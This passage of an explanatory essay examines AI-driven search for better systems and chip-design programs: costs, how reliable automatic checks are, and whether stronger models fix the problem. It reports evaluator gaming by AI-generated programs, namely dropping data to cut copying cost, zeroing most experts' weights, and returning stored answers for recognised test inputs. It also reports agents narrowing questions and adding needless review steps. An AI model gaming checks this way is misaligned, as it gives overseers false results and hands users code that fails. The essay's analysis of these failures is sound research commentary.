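| Improve a team of language-model agents | 7% better | 100 | $15 |
| Compress a model | Similar size, 14.2% worse predictions | 200 | $20 |

The 1,870 edits cost at most $132, or about 7 cents each. This excludes the researchers' time to set up each task, which took from a few hours to a few days. One day of a researcher's time would cost more than any of the searches.

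Cheng and colleagues also list what went wrong, based on a language model's reading of 420 search records. About a third of the failures were programs that did not run or used too many resources. In roughly half, the search stalled, for instance by repeatedly renaming variables. Both kinds of failure waste only computing time, so they fit the argument. The remaining programs ran but were flawed or no better than the baseline, and some of them scored well. In the task with a team of agents, the evaluator deducted points for each failure it detected, including failures of verification. One version removed the agent that verified the others' work, and the team then completed 30% of its programming tasks, down from 40%.

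The same group later ran a more systematic test, reported in *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It covered ten tasks, three search systems and two models, with three runs of up to 100 edits for each combination. The average of the three runs beat the human baseline in 38 of the 60 combinations, tied with it in 4 and fell short in 18. No combination beat the baseline on copying data between clouds or on the team of agents. Some programs also relied on loopholes. One cut the cost of copying data by 90% by leaving some of the data out. Another appeared to balance a model's load well because it gave zero weight to 97% of the model's experts, the sub-networks that share the work.

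### How many accepted proposals are good

Suppose 3% of a system's proposals are good, and a check passes 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, 285 of the 300 good ones pass, along with 485 of the 9,700 bad ones, so only 37% of the 770 accepted proposals are good. If the check instead passes 0.1% of the bad ones, about 10 get through and 97% of the accepted proposals are good.

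This is an application of Bayes' rule. If p is the share of proposals that are good, s the share of good ones that pass and f the share of bad ones that pass, then

share of accepted proposals that are good = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The table keeps s at 95%. Its first row uses 16.9%, the share of planted faults that KernelBench's original check missed.

| Bad proposals that pass | If 0.3% of proposals are good | If 3% are good | If 30% are good |
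|---|---|---|---|
| 16.9% | 2% | 15% | 71% |
| 5% | 5% | 37% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% | 99.8% |

A low success rate matters because it requires a stricter check. If good proposals are already rare and become ten times rarer, the check has to let through about a tenth as many bad ones to keep the accepted set equally reliable.

Making more attempts does not solve this, because someone who keeps sampling until a proposal passes will still end up with a good one 37% of the time in the first example. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make the same point in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* about programs that only have to pass unit tests. In their experiments on short programming tasks, the best number of attempts was often below 10 once they counted the harm from wrong programs that passed.

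A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. With two independent checks at the rates in the example, 0.25% of bad proposals and 90% of good ones would pass both, so 92% of accepted proposals would be good. Running the same tests twice would add almost nothing. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026), a survey of AI agents for chip design, lists among its open problems the question of when review by a second model or a person is independent enough.

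Checks can also reject good proposals. In *Let the Barbarians In*, one of the three search systems rejected 89% to 97% of proposals on a network task whose results varied randomly between runs. It compared programs on small, noisy samples, so some of the rejected proposals may have been improvements.

### What a good change has to be worth

Suppose a search generates N proposals, and each costs c to produce and check automatically. A proposals pass, and each takes a reviewer time worth r. B bad ones get past the reviewers too, and each causes damage of L. If the project adopts G good changes, the search breaks even when the average good change is worth

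V = (N × c + A × r + B × L) / G

The 10,000 proposals from before cost 10 cents each in computing. In this hypothetical example, a review costs $75, reviewers accept every good change but miss a tenth of the bad ones, and each bad change in production costs $2,000. The strict check passes 0.1% of bad proposals and raises the computing cost to $1 per proposal.

| Cost (invented figures) | Who bears it | Loose check (5%) | Strict check (0.1%) |
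|---|---|---|---|
| Generating and checking | The team running the search | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Review | The code's maintainers | $57,750 | $22,100 |
| Damage from bad changes | Users and maintainers | $97,000 | $1,940 |
| Total | | $155,750 | $34,040 |
| Break-even value of a good change | | $546 | $119 |

With the loose check, computing makes up less than 1% of the total cost. The strict check raises computing costs tenfold but cuts the total by more than three quarters. However, a team that pays only for computing spends $3.50 per good change with the loose check and $35 with the strict one, so it has a reason to choose the loose check and leave the rest to the maintainers. Google's estimate for ECO similarly included model fees but not reviewers' time.

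The break-even value also rises if reviewers reject good changes, doubling if they reject half of them. But a change like the Borg formula is worth so much that even thousands of failed attempts would hardly matter.

Some checks are expensive even without human reviewers. Cheng and colleagues warn that if each evaluation takes hours and costs hundreds of dollars, a search could take months and cost hundreds of thousands. They therefore consider training runs across thousands of GPUs a poor fit for this kind of search.

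### Whether the evaluator measures what people want

A program can score well without exploiting the evaluator and still perform badly in use, because the evaluator covers only some workloads. In *AIChilles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 30 AI-written programs for five of the tasks in *Barbarians at the Gate*. Each was the highest-scoring program from one of three search systems with one of two models. They searched for valid workloads on which these programs did worse than the original human-written ones, and found 49 distinct weaknesses. In 25 the new program was much slower, in 11 it used much more memory, in 7 it failed outright and in 6 it gave a worse solution.

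Added complexity caused some of these problems. The human program for assigning models to GPUs has 45 lines and places each model on the least loaded GPU. One AI version has 456 lines, tries many orderings and repeatedly tests swaps between GPUs. It scores better on the benchmark, but its running time grows much faster with the number of GPUs. If demand changes while the program is still running, the old placement stays in use. Somebody also has to maintain the extra 411 lines, and the benchmark score doesn't measure that work. *Let the Barbarians In* recommends deducting points for long programs.

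Zhou and colleagues deliberately searched for bad workloads, so their count does not show how often users would meet one. But when they penalised these weaknesses during the search, the final programs avoided them and the gains shrank, in some cases leaving the programs barely better than the human one. Part of the original improvement had therefore come from sacrificing robustness. For the GPU-assignment task, the extra check cost only about $9 in model fees and used 2.4 processor-hours, which supports the third premise.

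Simulators add another gap because they leave out details of the real system. One that omits competition for network bandwidth, for example, may give a high score to a design that sends too much data. *AI-Driven Research for Databases* (2026) describes a remedy for simulators of the part of the PostgreSQL database that decides which data to keep in memory. The researchers let the AI adjust the simulator to match measurements from PostgreSQL, then run the more resource-intensive test, in PostgreSQL itself, on only the few best policies.

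Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, agrees that AI will be most effective where reliable checks exist. But in *Is Systems Research Really Just About Making Numbers Bigger?* (2025), he adds that systems research has overfitted its benchmarks for decades, and that some benchmarks represent real workloads so poorly that they mean little. Searching faster for higher scores makes the choice of what to measure more important, and he considers that choice much harder than the optimisation.

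### Eight trials in chip-design software

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap*, tried this kind of research on chip-design software. One faculty member and seven students, some of whom had never published a paper, gave AI agents eight problems, several of them outside the team's expertise. They set demanding goals but let the agents choose the algorithms. For engineering problems, a separate program that the agents could not edit scored the results.

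| Problem | What the agents produced | What further checks showed |
|---|---|---|
| Connect points with little wire and short paths | A method within twice the lower bound on both measures | The researchers reconstructed the proof, but an exact fast method remained out of reach |
| Simplify logic circuits | A proof that a tool needs only 31 of its 40 operations | Identical output on 66 circuits, with less computation |
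| Rewrite circuits with timing in mind | A way to evaluate alternatives in batches | The same choice in all 250 decisions tested, but a smaller advantage over stronger baselines |
| Merge cells before dividing a circuit | Conditions for merging safely | Better divisions, but a longer running time |
| Choose delays in a clock network | Fewer calls to a solver | Solving the whole problem at once was faster |
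| Choose alternative circuit parts | Exact solutions to a simplified model | The finished design could get worse |
| Place cells on a chip | Theorems and working components | The full program missed its goal of a 5% improvement |
| Optimise circuits for reprogrammable chips | A program that passed hundreds of checks | It returned stored answers, though later work produced a real method |

The last case shows that a correct check can fail to test what matters. The program recognised each test input and looked up a good circuit that somebody had already found. Every circuit it returned worked, so it passed the equivalence checks, but it could not optimise anything new. Testing it on inputs missing from its store revealed this.

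People mostly intervened to keep the agents on the intended problem. In the placement trial, they rejected theorems that became easy only because the agents had narrowed the question. Their technical advice sometimes helped. A suggestion to use batching sped up the circuit rewriting, but a suggestion in another trial to include electrical resistance and capacitance did not improve the results. In the logic trial, 4 of the 16 interventions that the team analysed reduced checking by stopping agents from adding reviews and procedures that no longer helped.

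The supervising author estimates that this took a few active hours a week. But in three of the longer projects, 84% to 87% of the calendar time came after the first concrete milestone and went to implementation, stronger comparisons and revision. Zhu and colleagues expect human attention to become the limiting resource, because a plausible argument can take hours to reconstruct and even longer to compare with earlier work.

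The team chose and reported the eight trials itself, and eight are too few to establish a general success rate. The team also had AI classify 2,380 recent papers in the field from their titles and abstracts, and 97.7% described work that a computer could evaluate without physical experiments or human participants. Automatic checking is therefore possible for most of this research, but it can test the wrong thing, as it did in the trials with the simplified model and the stored answers.

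### Whether better proofs and models will remove the problem

One reply is that proof tools will soon catch nearly all incorrect proposals. Progress on consensus protocols, which let several computers agree on the order of commands even if some fail, supports this view. In October 2025, Cheng and colleagues called these protocols a poor fit for AI search because their parts interact in complicated ways. A year later, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues reported in *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) that an AI agent had designed a faster one.

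The researchers first gave a general-purpose agent 20 rounds to improve existing code. Its best version had an 8% lower average delay than SwiftPaxos, a leading protocol, but the versions from rounds 3 to 14 could become unavailable even when most of the machines worked. The researchers then built a system with a library of known techniques, a reusable code skeleton and tools for writing proofs in Lean. In about 24 hours, and for about $199 in model fees, it produced a protocol with a machine-checked safety proof. The protocol's average delay was 12.2% lower than the best alternative's when half the commands were writes, and 33.3% lower when 5% were writes. With many writes, however, the slowest 1% of requests took 13.8% longer.

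The proof shows that the computers never disagree in a model of the protocol, but not that every request eventually finishes. The speed still had to be measured on particular networks and workloads. Burgelin and colleagues conclude that an expert is still needed before, during and after the search.

Another reply is that stronger models will judge their own results better. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho et al., 2026) tested this by planting errors, one at a time, in a simulator that recommends designs for running language models. Each error appeared in two problems, one where the recommendation was still right and one where the error made it wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved both problems in 79 of 87 attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 65, while the other 11 models did so in fewer than half. Newer models generally did better within each family, which supports the reply.

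Across the models, about a quarter of the responses that identified the error still chose the wrong design. When Hwang and colleagues told two weaker models to inspect the simulator's code, both found the error more often, but their choices did not consistently improve. The test covers one type of system, and its answer key comes from another simulator, so it does not show how well these models would judge results on real hardware.

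Stronger models may also become better at exploiting a weak evaluator. The developers of two search systems that Zhou and colleagues tested acknowledged this risk for evaluators that reward only the benchmark score. Suppose a better model raises the share of good proposals from 3% to 30%, but its bad proposals pass the evaluator 50% of the time instead of 5%. The share of accepted proposals that are good would then rise only from 37% to 45%.
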